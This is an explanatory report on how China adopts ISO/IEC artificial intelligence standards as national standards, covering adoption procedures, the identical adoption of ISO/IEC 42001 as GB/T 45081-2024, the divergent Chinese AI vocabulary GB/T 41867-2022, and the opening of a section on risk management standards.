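# How China adopts the ISO/IEC artificial intelligence standards as national standards

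## What does it mean for China to adopt an international AI standard?

A technical standard is a consensus document from a recognised body that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The main international source of artificial intelligence (AI) standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its standards cover topics such as terminology, data quality, risk management and how organisations govern their use of AI. No country has to adopt them. Each national standards body decides, for each document, whether to reissue the international text as it is, reissue it with changes or write its own.

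The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves projects for national standards and issues the finished documents. Technical committees draft them. TC28 is the committee for information technology, and its AI subcommittee, SAC/TC28/SC42, mirrors the international SC 42. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the Chinese subcommittee's secretariat.

Much of what outsiders know about the subcommittee comes from the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), a project financed by European institutions and standards bodies. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) lists 27 working groups, 62 expert members and 602 member companies, with 106 experts registered at SC 42. Registration is a poor measure of activity, though. SESEC's *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that in December 2023 the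 secretariat planned to remove 42 of its 85 registered experts for inactivity.

### Types of Chinese standard

The general rules are in 市场监管总局's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), the Measures for the Administration of National Standards, which the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) put into force in March 2023. They give national standards different codes according to their force:

- GB marks a mandatory standard. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails it.
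- GB/T marks a voluntary standard. The state encourages its use, including in government procurement.
- GB/Z marks a technical guidance document, for technology that is still developing.

Sector standards rank below national standards and apply within one industry. SESEC reported that if SAC judges that a proposed standard mainly regulates how particular industries use AI, the project can go forward only as a sector standard. Industry associations also issue standards, such as the T/CESA series, and the general rules allow a successful association standard to become a national one. GB/Z guidance documents can also be upgraded. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), experts at the subcommittee's December 2025 meetings expected that some guidance documents on AI agents might later become voluntary or even mandatory standards.

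### The three degrees of correspondence

The terms for comparing a national standard with an international one come from ISO/IEC's *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), known as Guide 21-1. The guide is still current, and its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC (2005), says it was confirmed on 12 October 2023. China's own drafting rules for adoption are in GB/T 1.2-2020, the Standardization Administration of China's *Directives for standardization* (2020). The legal framework is set by *采用国际标准管理办法* (2025), the Administrative Measures for the Adoption of International Standards, which the State Administration for Market Regulation (市场监管总局) issued in March 2025. The measures replaced rules from 2001 on 1 June 2025.

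An **identical (IDT)** national standard has the same technical content and structure as the original, and either the same wording or an exact translation. Guide 21-1 allows a short list of editorial changes. A country may correct misprints, include published amendments, change the title to fit a national series, replace a word with a local synonym, drop the introductory material or add a purely informative annex. None of these edits may change a requirement. Under the guide's "vice versa principle", whatever complies with one document must also comply with the other.

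A **modified (MOD)** adoption may make technical changes if the national standard identifies and explains them. The national standard may contain less or more than the original, alter part of it, or offer an alternative of equal status. Its structure may change only if readers can still easily compare the two texts. Complying with one standard no longer automatically means complying with the other. China's 2025 Measures also require a modified adoption to keep most of the original's content and its important clauses. Acceptable reasons for changes under the Measures include health and safety, national security, ecological security, and differences in climate, geography or technology.

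A national standard is **not equivalent (NEQ)** to the international one if it differs in content and structure without clearly identifying the changes, or if it keeps only a minority of the international provisions. Guide 21-1 states that this "does not constitute an adoption", and GB/T 1.2-2020 likewise counts only the identical and modified degrees as adoption. The 2025 Measures do not list NEQ.

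These degrees depend on disclosure as well as content. Under Guide 21-1, a national standard that reproduces an entire international text and adds its own requirements is modified if it lists and explains the additions, and not equivalent (NEQ) if it doesn't. The NEQ label therefore doesn't show how much of the international text a national standard keeps. The guide's reason for disclosure is that it keeps prompting people to ask whether a deviation is still necessary, since a hidden deviation can remain after its justification is gone.

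Under Guide 21-1, a national standard also counts as modified rather than identical if it replaces a normative reference (another document that users need in order to apply the standard) with anything other than an identical national version. This constrains the adoption of AI standards, which use one another's definitions.

### From proposal to publication

An adoption follows the ordinary route for a national standard, with extra checks and a shorter deadline. For a voluntary standard, the two sets of Measures together produce this sequence:

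1. **Screening.** The Chinese mirror body tracks the international work and reports to the relevant committee within 30 days of each completed stage. Officials and committees then analyse whether the standard suits China. They consider Chinese law, industrial policy, natural conditions, customs, the technical level and direction of the document, and its expected benefits.
2. **Proposal.** Companies, associations, government departments and individual citizens can all suggest a standard. If the idea survives evaluation, the technical committee applies to SAC after a ministry or industry association has reviewed the application. The file contains a draft and a form stating the intended degree of adoption. For a modified adoption, the draft must already set out the technical differences.
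3. **Plan.** A specialist evaluation body assesses the project, including its compliance with the copyright policy of the international organisation. SAC invites public comment, normally for at least 30 days. If it approves, it issues a plan with a number such as 20221791-T-469, in which the first four digits give the year, T means voluntary (Z would mean guidance) and the last group identifies the responsible department.
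4. **Drafting.** A working group writes the Chinese text and an explanatory memorandum. It normally has 12 months from the plan to the submission for approval if the international standard already exists, against 18 for other voluntary standards. SAC can extend either limit by up to six months. If the international text is still in preparation, the 2025 Measures encourage China to draft its version at the same time.
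5. **Comment and review.** The draft and memorandum go out for public comment, normally for at least 60 days. The committee revises the draft and examines it at a review meeting.
6. **Approval.** The committee submits the final draft with a Chinese translation of the original and, for a modified adoption, a statement of differences. The evaluation body checks the file. SAC then approves, numbers and announces the standard.

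SAC gives adoption projects priority at the planning stage, so the procedure favours adoption over original drafting, at least on paper. The 2025 Measures particularly encourage identical adoption and give priority to basic standards, such as those on terminology and classification.

When ISO and IEC amend a standard that China has adopted, the Chinese committee has to study whether the changes suit China. Small applicable changes lead to an amendment of the Chinese standard, and large ones to its revision or withdrawal. National standards also come up for review, normally at least every five years.

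### Where to find the declared degree

Under GB/T 1.2-2020, the degree appears on the standard's cover, in brackets below the English title. It follows the number of the international document, as in "ISO 9000:2015, IDT". GB/T 1.2-2020 is itself marked NEQ (not equivalent) against ISO/IEC Guide 21, so China's rules for adopting international documents do not adopt the international rules.

An identical adoption also has a double number, the Chinese one followed by the international one. Modified and non-equivalent standards cannot use it. The double number appears only on the front and back covers, in the page headers and on the copyright page, so readers may not be able to identify an identical adoption from an ordinary citation. For example, ISO/IEC 42001:2023 appears on the cover of the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial Intelligence Management System* (2024), but not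 in the citation "GB/T 45081-2024".

The foreword of a modified standard lists the changes in structure and the technical deviations with their reasons, or refers to an annex that does. If there are many deviations, a vertical line in the margin marks the affected clauses. If the drafters did not adopt an international standard, the general rules require the explanatory memorandum from the drafting stage to explain why.

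Official plan lists show whether a project still under way is meant to adopt an international standard. SAC's notice of October 2025, 国家标准委 (2025), covers 499 projects and has a column for the number of the adopted standard. A project on wheelchair seating lists ISO 16840-3:2022 there and has a 12-month schedule. The entry above it, on valuing e-commerce brands, lists no standard and has a 16-month schedule. SAC can adjust a plan during the work, so an entry is only evidence of intent. The cover of the published standard confirms whether it adopts an international one.

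Library catalogues need more careful reading, because listing a document as "similar" is not evidence of adoption. The entry for the management system project, *人工智能 管理体系* (2022), lists ISO/IEC 42001 as similar, but it also lists a paper on AI in building controls and a Russian standard.

### Copyright and access

SAC ordinarily publishes the text of national standards on a public website. But ISO and IEC hold the copyright in the standards that China adopts, and a translation reproduces their content, so Article 18 of the 2025 Measures makes publication of an adopted text subject to the international organisation's copyright policy. SESEC's *Translation of China’s Administrative Measures for the Adoption of International Standards* (2025) translates 版权 in this article as "intellectual property rights", but the Chinese word means "copyright", which is narrower.

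Under the ordinary rule, standards that Chinese drafters wrote themselves are free to read, but faithful copies of ISO/IEC texts may be available only for purchase. The Chinese standards that follow the ISO/IEC originals most closely may therefore be the hardest to obtain for readers who want to compare the two.

### A policy of conversion, with room to choose

At the Chinese AI subcommittee's plenary meeting in December 2023, participants heard that SAC requires the conversion, "in principle", of all SC 42 standards "that should be converted". SESEC reported that the aim was to avoid duplicating international work, and read the requirement as a sign of China's alignment with the international community. The wording leaves open which standards "should" be converted, so it is much looser than a commitment to adopt them all. The screening questions on industrial policy and technical direction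 also give officials ample grounds for leaving a standard out.

After a year and a half, in July 2025, the working group responsible for international standards had adopted only two SC 42 documents, according to SESEC, one on terminology and one on management systems. SESEC does not give the degree of adoption for either, so its account does not settle the status of the vocabulary standard, GB/T 41867-2022. That same month, CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) counted 81 SC 42 standards. This figure seems to include unfinished work, since three of the nine that China led were still in development, but two is a small share even if many of the 81 were drafts.

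In June 2024, four Chinese government bodies, including SAC, issued guidelines on AI standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published them in English as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025). The guidelines call for more than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026 and for China to help write at least 20 international ones. They also encourage Chinese companies and public institutions to draft international standards jointly with foreign partners. China could meet both targets without adopting any SC 42 document as a national standard.

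### The size of the Chinese system

It is hard to say how many Chinese AI standards exist. At the end of 2023, the subcommittee had five published national standards and 11 in development. SESEC's July 2025 report listed 83 national and 53 sector standards as "published" across the Chinese AI standards framework. Its December report also gives 83 national standards for July, but 197 sector standards, and describes all 280 as "identified". By December, according to the same report, the total had grown to 344, with 136 national and 208 sector standards.

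The December reading is safer. That report calls the 344 standards "planned" and refers to the latest additions as projects, which suggests that the total includes both finished and unfinished standards. The July report may also contain a labelling error. Its 53 "sector" standards match the 53 national projects that the December report says were added, and 83 plus 53 makes 136, the December total for national standards. This could be a coincidence. Either way, 344 is the number of standards China had published or intended to write by the end of 2025, and neither report gives a reliable figure for how many were already in force.

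## How was ISO/IEC 42001 turned into a Chinese standard?

GB/T 45081-2024 is the Chinese version of ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the international standard for AI management systems. It is an identical adoption, and the only change listed in its foreword is a shorter title. SAC issued the plan for the project almost a year before ISO and IEC published the original, and the Chinese version came out a little over 11 months after the original.

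### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and processes by which it governs its development or use of AI. It doesn't set requirements for products, such as how accurate or safe a model must be. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services that include AI (ISO/IEC, 2023, scope clause), so both a hospital that buys an AI diagnostic tool and the company that built the tool can use the standard.

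The standard shares its clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions with other ISO management system standards, such as those on quality and information security. A company that already follows one of these can add AI to its existing system. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Clause 4 (context): the organisation works out its role for its AI systems, their intended purpose and the internal and external conditions that matter. It then documents which activities the management system covers.
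- Clause 5 (leadership): top management sets an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6 (planning): the organisation decides which risks are acceptable, designs its risk and impact assessments, and sets objectives.
- Clause 7 (support): this covers resources, staff competence, awareness, communication and documents.
- Clause 8 (operation): the organisation puts the assessments and risk treatment from clause 6 into practice.
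- Clause 9 (performance evaluation): this covers monitoring, internal audits and reviews by management.
- Clause 10 (improvement): the organisation corrects failures to meet the requirements and keeps improving the system.

The risk assessment in clause 6 starts from the organisation's AI objectives. The organisation estimates how each risk could affect it, individuals and societies, and how likely those effects are. It then compares the results with its own criteria and decides which risks to deal with first.

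The impact assessment covers what the deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of an AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies. For example, a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications might include bad loans and fines in its risk assessment, while its impact assessment would focus on the effects on applicants. The bank can use the impact assessment when it estimates the consequences of its risks.

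The organisation then chooses controls, meaning measures that maintain or modify risk. Annex A lists reference controls, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. The guidance covers nine areas:

- AI policy
- internal organisation
- resources
- impact assessment
- the life cycle of AI systems
- data
- information for interested parties
- the use of AI systems
- relations with third parties and customers

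Both annexes are normative, meaning they are part of the requirements, but an organisation doesn't have to apply every control in Annex A. It has to compare the controls it has chosen with that list to check that it has left out nothing necessary, and it has to consider the guidance in Annex B. It records the result in a "statement of applicability", which gives the reasons for including or excluding each control. Management then approves the risk treatment plan and accepts any remaining risk.

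### From plan to publication

SAC issued the plan for the Chinese standard, number 20221791-T-469, on 30 December 2022, according to the catalogue of China's national standards library. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023, so the Chinese project began before there was a final text to translate.

The Chinese AI subcommittee held its plenary meeting in Xi'an four days after ISO/IEC 42001 was published. SESEC's *Report on the Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that China intended to adopt the standard identically. The subcommittee considered it a useful basis for certification by outside bodies. The conversion was to follow soon, once SAC had addressed what SESEC calls "the patent issue" with ISO/IEC.

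SESEC doesn't explain the issue further, but it probably meant copyright, which is a regular part of China's adoption procedure. A patent would matter if users needed a patented invention to comply with the standard, but a standard about policies and audits is unlikely to depend on one. ISO and IEC also state in the foreword of ISO/IEC 42001 that they had received no notice of any such patent by the date of publication.

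The State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC issued GB/T 45081-2024 on 28 November 2024, and it took effect the same day. The foreword lists CESI first among 21 drafting organisations, which also include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the phone maker OPPO and a certification company, Beijing CESI Certification. They had little room to shape the requirements because the standard is an identical adoption of ISO/IEC 42001.

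### How closely the two texts match

ChineseStandard.net, a commercial vendor, has posted a rough English translation of the opening pages of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024). The vendor labels the translation a draft for illustration, so it is good evidence of the standard's structure but weak evidence of its exact wording.

In this translation, the foreword describes the Chinese standard as "equivalent" to ISO/IEC 42001. The word almost certainly translates 等同采用, the Chinese term for identical adoption. The foreword also uses the phrase "minimal editorial changes", which is likewise used for identical adoption. The only change it lists is to the title, which the drafters shortened to fit China's existing series of standards.

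| | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | GB/T 45081-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system | Artificial intelligence — Management system |
| Main text | 10 clauses | The same 10 clauses in the same order |
| Normative annexes | A (controls) and B (guidance) | The same |
| Informative annexes | C (objectives and risk sources) and D (use across sectors) | The same |
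| Normative reference | ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | The same |
| Introduction | Two pages | None in the translated contents list |

The contents list in ISO/IEC (2023) matches that of the Chinese version heading by heading, from 4.1 on understanding the organisation to 10.2 on corrective action. The Chinese text is more compact throughout, so the shorter Annex B (19 pages, compared with 25 in the original) doesn't suggest cuts.

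The only structural difference is the missing introduction. The adoption rules allow drafters to drop it, but the Chinese foreword doesn't mention that they did. It may be missing only from the vendor's translation.

The scope clause also differs in two small ways. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help organisations develop, provide or use AI "responsibly", a word that the translation lacks. The translation refers to "applicable regulatory requirements" where the original has only "applicable requirements". Neither difference is good evidence of a deliberate Chinese change. The sentence without "responsibly" is also missing its subject, which suggests poor translation. The catalogue description of the European version, ISO/IEC (2026), contains "regulatory" too, although that version adopts the same ISO text. The first four definitions, from "organization" to "management system", have the same order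 and meaning in both documents.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, GB/T 45081 has ISO/IEC 22989:2022, the international standard on AI concepts and terminology, as a normative reference and takes its vocabulary directly from it. It does not list China's own AI terminology standard, GB/T 41867-2022, as a normative reference. If the drafters had substituted a Chinese terminology standard that wasn't an identical adoption of ISO/IEC 22989, GB/T 45081 would have become a modified adoption. Keeping the ISO/IEC reference avoids this, but users of the Chinese standard need an international document to interpret it.

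### The same requirements under different laws

Even with identical wording, organisations in China and Europe may need different AI policies and controls to comply with the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 requires every AI policy to include a commitment to meet "applicable requirements", but doesn't list them. It also requires organisations to identify the external issues that affect their AI management. The notes to that clause mention laws, prohibited uses of AI, regulators' decisions and local culture, values and ethics. External requirements can also affect which controls an organisation may leave out.

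A Chinese guide on managing legal compliance for general-purpose large models, T/ISC 0080-2025, gives an idea of what a company in China has to add. The guide, an association standard from the Internet Society of China, draws on Chinese rules about:

- recommendation algorithms
- "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media
- generative AI services
- the labelling of AI-generated content, which also has a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025

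It also covers the official filing of models and the safety of their content. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention these Chinese rules, but a Chinese company could handle all of them within a management system that conforms to it.

Parts of the guide's opening resemble the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001. Both advise organisations to concentrate on the special features of AI, and both allow different safeguards where AI creates additional concerns. Unlike GB/T 45081, the guide lists China's own AI terminology standard as a normative reference.

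ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own limits on acceptable risk and each country set the legal limits. This probably made identical adoption easier, because China could keep its own rules without changing a clause. Slovenia also published an identical version in November 2025, and an identical European version followed in March 2026.

### Certification in China

An organisation can apply ISO/IEC 42001 without outside checks, but many want an independent auditor's certificate to show customers and partners. In December 2023, SESEC reported that China's national certification and accreditation administration would support use of the standard, as it does for the ISO 9000 series on quality management.

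This support can involve detailed certification rules, as it does in quality management. The administration issued new rules for that field in August 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They set requirements for certification bodies and their staff, and cover each stage from the application and first audit to later surveillance and recertification. SESEC's report doesn't show whether AI management systems would get equally detailed rules.

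CNAS, China's accreditation service, checks the organizations that certify others. In February 2024 People's Daily Online reported that CNAS experts had also called for faster work on AI certification and accreditation schemes, partly to help Chinese companies abroad. The experts wanted China to propose its own standards and schemes for assessing AI and to get other countries to accept them. The article describes ISO/IEC 42001 as still under development, although ISO and IEC had published it more than six weeks earlier.

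Companies in China began to obtain certificates before the Chinese version existed. In July 2024, the testing and certification company SGS announced that it had certified OrionStar Robotics (*Issuing China's First ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2024). The China Quality Certification Centre, CQC (2024), certified Alibaba Cloud on 28 August, three months before GB/T 45081 came out. CQC also calls its certificate "the first". Both claims can be true if CQC meant the first that it had issued itself. CQC says the certificate was also the first in the world from IQNET, an international network of certification bodies.

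An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover everything a company does with AI, because the company sets the boundaries of its own management system. When the certifier DNV issued its first accredited certificate for the standard in Greater China, to the device maker HONOR, the announcement referred to five applications with AI functions on HONOR's operating system.

All three certificates name ISO/IEC 42001, so they show demand for the international standard but not for GB/T 45081. For an identical adoption, the difference should matter little in substance, but it may matter commercially. Foreign customers are more likely to recognise the ISO number, while a Chinese buyer might ask for the national one. There is no reliable figure for how many organisations hold certificates to GB/T 45081.

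ISO/IEC 42001 has also influenced Chinese work outside certification. In October 2025 China began a project to develop a national standard for assessing the maturity of companies' AI use, led mainly by Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. It covers strategy, resources, application, management and efficiency. According to SESEC, the project builds on an association standard from January 2025 that referred to frameworks in ISO/IEC 42001. The Chinese AI subcommittee planned to promote the resulting maturity model to companies in 2026.

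### The companion standards

Three other international standards support ISO/IEC 42001:

- ISO/IEC 42005, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in May 2025, gives guidance on AI impact assessments. It covers when and how to carry them out, how to document them and how to connect them to risk management.
- ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. As ISO/IEC (2025) explains, these come on top of ISO/IEC 17021-1, and meeting them helps certifiers to show that they are competent and consistent.
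- ISO/IEC 38507, from April 2022, deals with the governance of AI by organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it for advice on AI policies and on how much risk to accept.

None of them is a normative reference in ISO/IEC 42001, so China could adopt the main standard without them. By July 2025, the Chinese working group on international standards had adopted two other SC 42 documents. The group planned to speed up adoption and give priority to "applicable" international standards, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). As of late 2026, there is no sign of a Chinese project to adopt ISO/IEC 42005, though SAC issues new plans throughout the year. It is unclear whether there are projects to adopt ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 38507.

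The impact assessment guidance is probably the most useful of the three for ordinary organisations. GB/T 45081 requires an impact assessment but has only about three pages of guidance on it, in Annex B. Organisations that want more detail can use ISO/IEC 42005 directly or develop their own method. Certifiers could work from the international text of ISO/IEC 42006, just as GB/T 45081 relies on the international vocabulary.

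## Did China adopt the international AI vocabulary and machine learning framework?

China does not appear to have formally adopted either document. Its own AI vocabulary, GB/T 41867-2022, reproduces some definitions from the international vocabulary almost word for word, but it is not identified as an adoption and omits most of the original. The international machine learning framework has no known Chinese version. Europe and the United States have adopted both documents unchanged.

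### What the international documents contain

The international vocabulary is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, published in July 2022. About 16 pages define terms, grouped under AI in general, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, natural language processing and computer vision. Another 40 pages or so explain how AI systems work, what they are used for and who is involved.

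Two of the explanatory parts are especially useful to people who write other standards. One describes an AI system's life cycle, from inception through design, testing, deployment and operation to retirement. The other describes stakeholder roles: AI providers, producers, customers, partners, "subjects" (those a system affects) and the relevant authorities. ISO/IEC labels the corrected version of December 2025 a "horizontal document", which means committees in different fields can build on it.

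ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), or ISO/IEC 23053, is narrower. It gives people a common way to describe a system that learns from data, and it divides such a system into four components:

- **Task:** the problem to solve, such as classification, clustering or detecting anomalies.
- **Model:** the part that training produces and that then handles new inputs.
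- **Data:** the material for training, testing and using the model.
- **Tools:** methods for preparing data, learning algorithms, optimisation methods and evaluation metrics.

In a spam filter, for example, the task is to classify messages, and the data are messages that people have already marked as spam or legitimate. A learning algorithm uses these data to produce the model, and metrics measure how often the model is wrong. The framework also covers the main approaches to machine learning, such as supervised and reinforcement learning, and the pipeline from acquiring data to deploying the model.

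### A shorter Chinese vocabulary

SAMR and SAC issued GB/T 41867-2022 on 12 October 2022, and it took effect on 1 May 2023. The vendor ChineseStandard.net has posted a draft translation of the first pages of this standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information technology* (2022). The foreword lists the drafting rules, the responsible committee (TC28) and the drafting organisations, but mentions no international standard. The list of drafters starts with CESI and Huawei, and includes Baidu, SenseTime, Tsinghua University, the National University of Defense Technology and IBM's Chinese subsidiary.

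The Chinese standard has no normative references. That is not evidence of independence from ISO/IEC, because ISO/IEC 22989 has none either.

The difference in structure is stronger evidence, because it rules out an identical adoption of ISO/IEC 22989. GB/T 41867 contains only definitions, in four groups: basic terms, key general technologies, technologies in particular fields, and safety and ethics. The definitions fill about eight pages, followed by a bibliography and an index. The standard has no chapters on concepts, the life cycle or stakeholders. Even if every Chinese definition matched an international one, it would still omit most of ISO/IEC 22989.

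### The definitions side by side

Two later Chinese documents quote parts of GB/T 41867 in the original language. One is TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI from the secretariat of China's cybersecurity standards committee. The other is Tsinghua University's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), a glossary for research on AI and international security. Together with the vendor's translation, they allow a comparison of several terms:

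| Term | ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | GB/T 41867-2022, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems" | Research and development of mechanisms and applications related to AI systems |
| AI system | Engineered system that produces content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs for objectives set by humans | A type of engineered system that produces content, predictions, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs for objectives set by humans |
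| AI server | Not among the general AI terms | Server that provides high-performance computing for AI applications |
| AI cluster | Not among the general AI terms | Collection of AI computing units under unified control |

Both vocabularies define "artificial intelligence" as a discipline rather than a property of machines. The Chinese entry omits the international entry's note that AI research can take place in many fields, including the humanities. The two entries for "AI system" are closer, because the Chinese one also reproduces both of the original's notes, one on using models to represent data, knowledge and processes, and the other on levels of automation.

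The remaining differences look like ordinary results of translation. For example, the Chinese word 预测 can mean either "forecast" or "prediction". The two standards were published less than three months apart, so the Chinese drafters probably worked from a late draft of the international text.

There is less evidence on trustworthiness terms. The technology industry association ITI (2022) uses the ISO definition of explainability, which is an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. ITI adds that an explanation should show why the system made a decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one.

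The Tsinghua glossary likewise describes explainability as giving people understandable reasons for a system's decisions, not as arguing that the decisions were good. The entry draws on four documents, including both vocabularies, but doesn't quote any of them directly. The two concepts are clearly similar, but it is uncertain whether GB/T 41867 copies the ISO wording here, as it does for "AI system".

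The Chinese vocabulary differs most clearly from ISO/IEC 22989 in its hardware terms. It distinguishes general-purpose servers with added AI accelerator cards from servers designed specifically for AI, and it defines an AI accelerator as an integrated circuit with an architecture suited to AI algorithms. The closest of the 35 general AI terms in ISO/IEC 22989 is "application specific integrated circuit", which covers any chip customised for a particular use.

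These additions help people write and apply other national standards. SESEC reported that by July 2025 the Chinese working group on chips and systems had published five, on subjects such as performance tests for AI servers and common interfaces for different kinds of accelerator. People who use such standards need to agree on what an AI server is, and ISO/IEC 22989 does not define the term.

### Why SESEC counted two adoptions

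In July 2025, SESEC counted two adoptions, one on management systems and one on terminology. The first is GB/T 45081. The second is most likely GB/T 41867, which is an adoption only in the loose sense that it borrows from ISO/IEC 22989.

SESEC may have meant a separate Chinese translation of ISO/IEC 22989, but later documents make this unlikely. GB/T 45081, from November 2024, refers directly to the international vocabulary, although its drafters could have substituted an identical Chinese version had one existed. The TC260 draft of January 2026 takes its definitions of AI and AI systems from GB/T 41867 and lists ISO/IEC 22989 only under its international number. A full Chinese translation would have been an obvious document to cite in both cases.

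So the number of formal adoptions by July 2025 was probably one, not two. The vendor's translation of GB/T 41867 is only a draft and could have dropped a line about ISO/IEC 22989 from the foreword, but such a line would at most change the declared relationship, and the chapters would still be missing.

Some of the missing material has reached China by other routes. According to the Tsinghua glossary, a 2021 white paper from CESI had already presented the life cycle model from ISO/IEC 22989, a year before the international standard came out. The TC260 guide uses a similar sequence of seven stages:

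1. planning
2. design and development
3. verification and validation
4. deployment
5. operation and monitoring
6. continuing evaluation
7. retirement

The international version has eight stages, with continuous validation and re-evaluation as separate steps.

The guide's stakeholder roles differ more. They are data providers, those who build and deploy a system, those who operate it and those who use it. None is equivalent to the international "AI subject". A job applicant whose CV an employer screens with AI is affected by the system but doesn't use it, so the Chinese list has no role for the applicant.

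### No known Chinese version of ISO/IEC 23053

The machine learning framework, ISO/IEC 23053, is not on SESEC's list of two adopted standards, which is the best evidence that China had not adopted it by July 2025. As of November 2024, its entry in China's national standards library also showed no related Chinese standard, but this is weaker evidence because the fields for related and similar documents were empty. Neither source rules out a project that SAC approved after July 2025.

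China has instead concentrated on standards for particular machine learning technologies. SESEC reported that the working group on models and algorithms had published eight national standards, on topics including deep learning, neural network compression and large models. Three of these cover general-purpose large language models and were written partly to resolve inconsistent terminology in the industry.

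In July 2025, the Chinese working group responsible for international standards discussed a planned ISO/IEC standard for describing machine learning models.

### Adoption in Europe, the United States and Japan

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved the text of ISO/IEC 23053 "without any modification" in June 2023. National standards bodies in 34 countries had until December 2023 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The European version of ISO/IEC 22989 also dates from June 2023, and the British edition is BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023).

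The United States adopted the documents separately. Its information technology standards committee, INCITS, lists both as identical national adoptions: *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems using Machine Learning (ML)* (2022) and *Information technology* (2023).

Japan is a better comparison for China, since it also had to translate the vocabulary. The Japanese Standards Association (2023) published JIS X 22989 on 21 August 2023, 13 months after ISO/IEC 22989. The Japanese text keeps the original's technical content and structure, including the chapters on concepts, the life cycle and stakeholders. The Japanese drafters marked the explanatory notes they added with a dotted underline to distinguish them from the international text.

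Translation was therefore not a serious obstacle to identical adoption. Speed may have been a factor, since the Chinese vocabulary came out ten months before the Japanese one. But China could have issued its own vocabulary first and translated ISO/IEC 22989 later, or kept the full international text and added its hardware terms as a declared modification. There is no public explanation of why it did neither.

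### Generative AI could widen the gap

The Chinese and international vocabularies both predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. SC 42 has since drafted an amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). SC 42's members voted on the draft between 25 August and 17 November 2025. The amendment was still unpublished in April 2026, so its wording may still change. At that time, the European version was forecast for March 2027.

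The draft adds 17 entries to the vocabulary, including "generative AI", "foundation model", "large language model", "token", "transformer", "diffusion model" and "prompt". It also adds explanations of AI alignment (the effort to keep AI systems in line with human values and expectations) and retrieval-augmented generation (in which a system looks up relevant material before it writes an answer).

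Countries with identical adoptions can adopt the new terms directly. The European bodies voted in parallel with the international vote, and Slovenia listed the draft as a proposed national amendment in November 2025. China's duty to study such amendments doesn't cover GB/T 41867, because it is not a declared adoption. The Chinese committee doesn't have to respond to the amendment before the standard's ordinary five-year review, due by October 2027, although it could start a revision at any time.

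Chinese drafters are already filling the gap with terms from several sources. Of the 14 terms that TC260 defines in its draft guide, only four come from GB/T 41867. Three come from newer Chinese standards, four from ISO and IEC documents, and three from the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a Chinese policy document.

One of the four international terms is "foundation model", which the guide translates closely from the draft amendment. It means an AI model that people can use for, or adapt to, a wide range of tasks. The guide also defines "large model", using the definition in a 2025 Chinese standard, GB/T 45288.1. This is a deep learning model that can handle complex tasks and generalise to some extent, normally with at least 100 million parameters (the values that training adjusts).

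The terms "foundation model" and "large model" overlap but are not interchangeable. A model with 50 million parameters could qualify as a foundation model if it were easy to adapt, but it would normally be too small to count as a large model. The draft amendment's definition of a large language model sets no minimum size.

The Chinese policy framework describes an agent as a system that "autonomously" perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts, usually with memory, planning and the use of tools. ISO/IEC calls an AI agent "automated" and reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goals or intended area of use without outside control. Most software agents that fit the Chinese description would not be autonomous in this sense, so translating "autonomously" literally could make a product seem much less controllable than it is.

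ISO/IEC also registered a second amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 on 27 October 2025. In June 2026 the project was still at the preparatory stage, before the committee draft, and its title does not indicate what the amendment will cover. China has no known version of ISO/IEC 23053, so it would need to adopt the framework before it could adopt any amendment.

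## Why does China write its own risk and trustworthiness standards?

China reissued ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, but its national standard on AI risk management combines the international risk process with a Chinese scoring system. Drafters of a planned standard on generative AI expect to depart just as far from the international text, even though China leads that international project. They argue that the international details won't suit China, and many of their colleagues want to publish early. The argument about local fit is plausible, but there is little evidence so far that China saves time by writing its own standards.

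### The international approach to AI risk

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, came out in February 2023. It is for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. It applies ISO 31000:2018, a general standard for managing any kind of risk, to AI. An organisation that follows the process goes through these steps:

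1. It decides which activities to examine and how much risk it will accept.
2. It identifies what could go wrong and why.
3. It analyses the possible consequences and how likely they are.
4. It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks need action.
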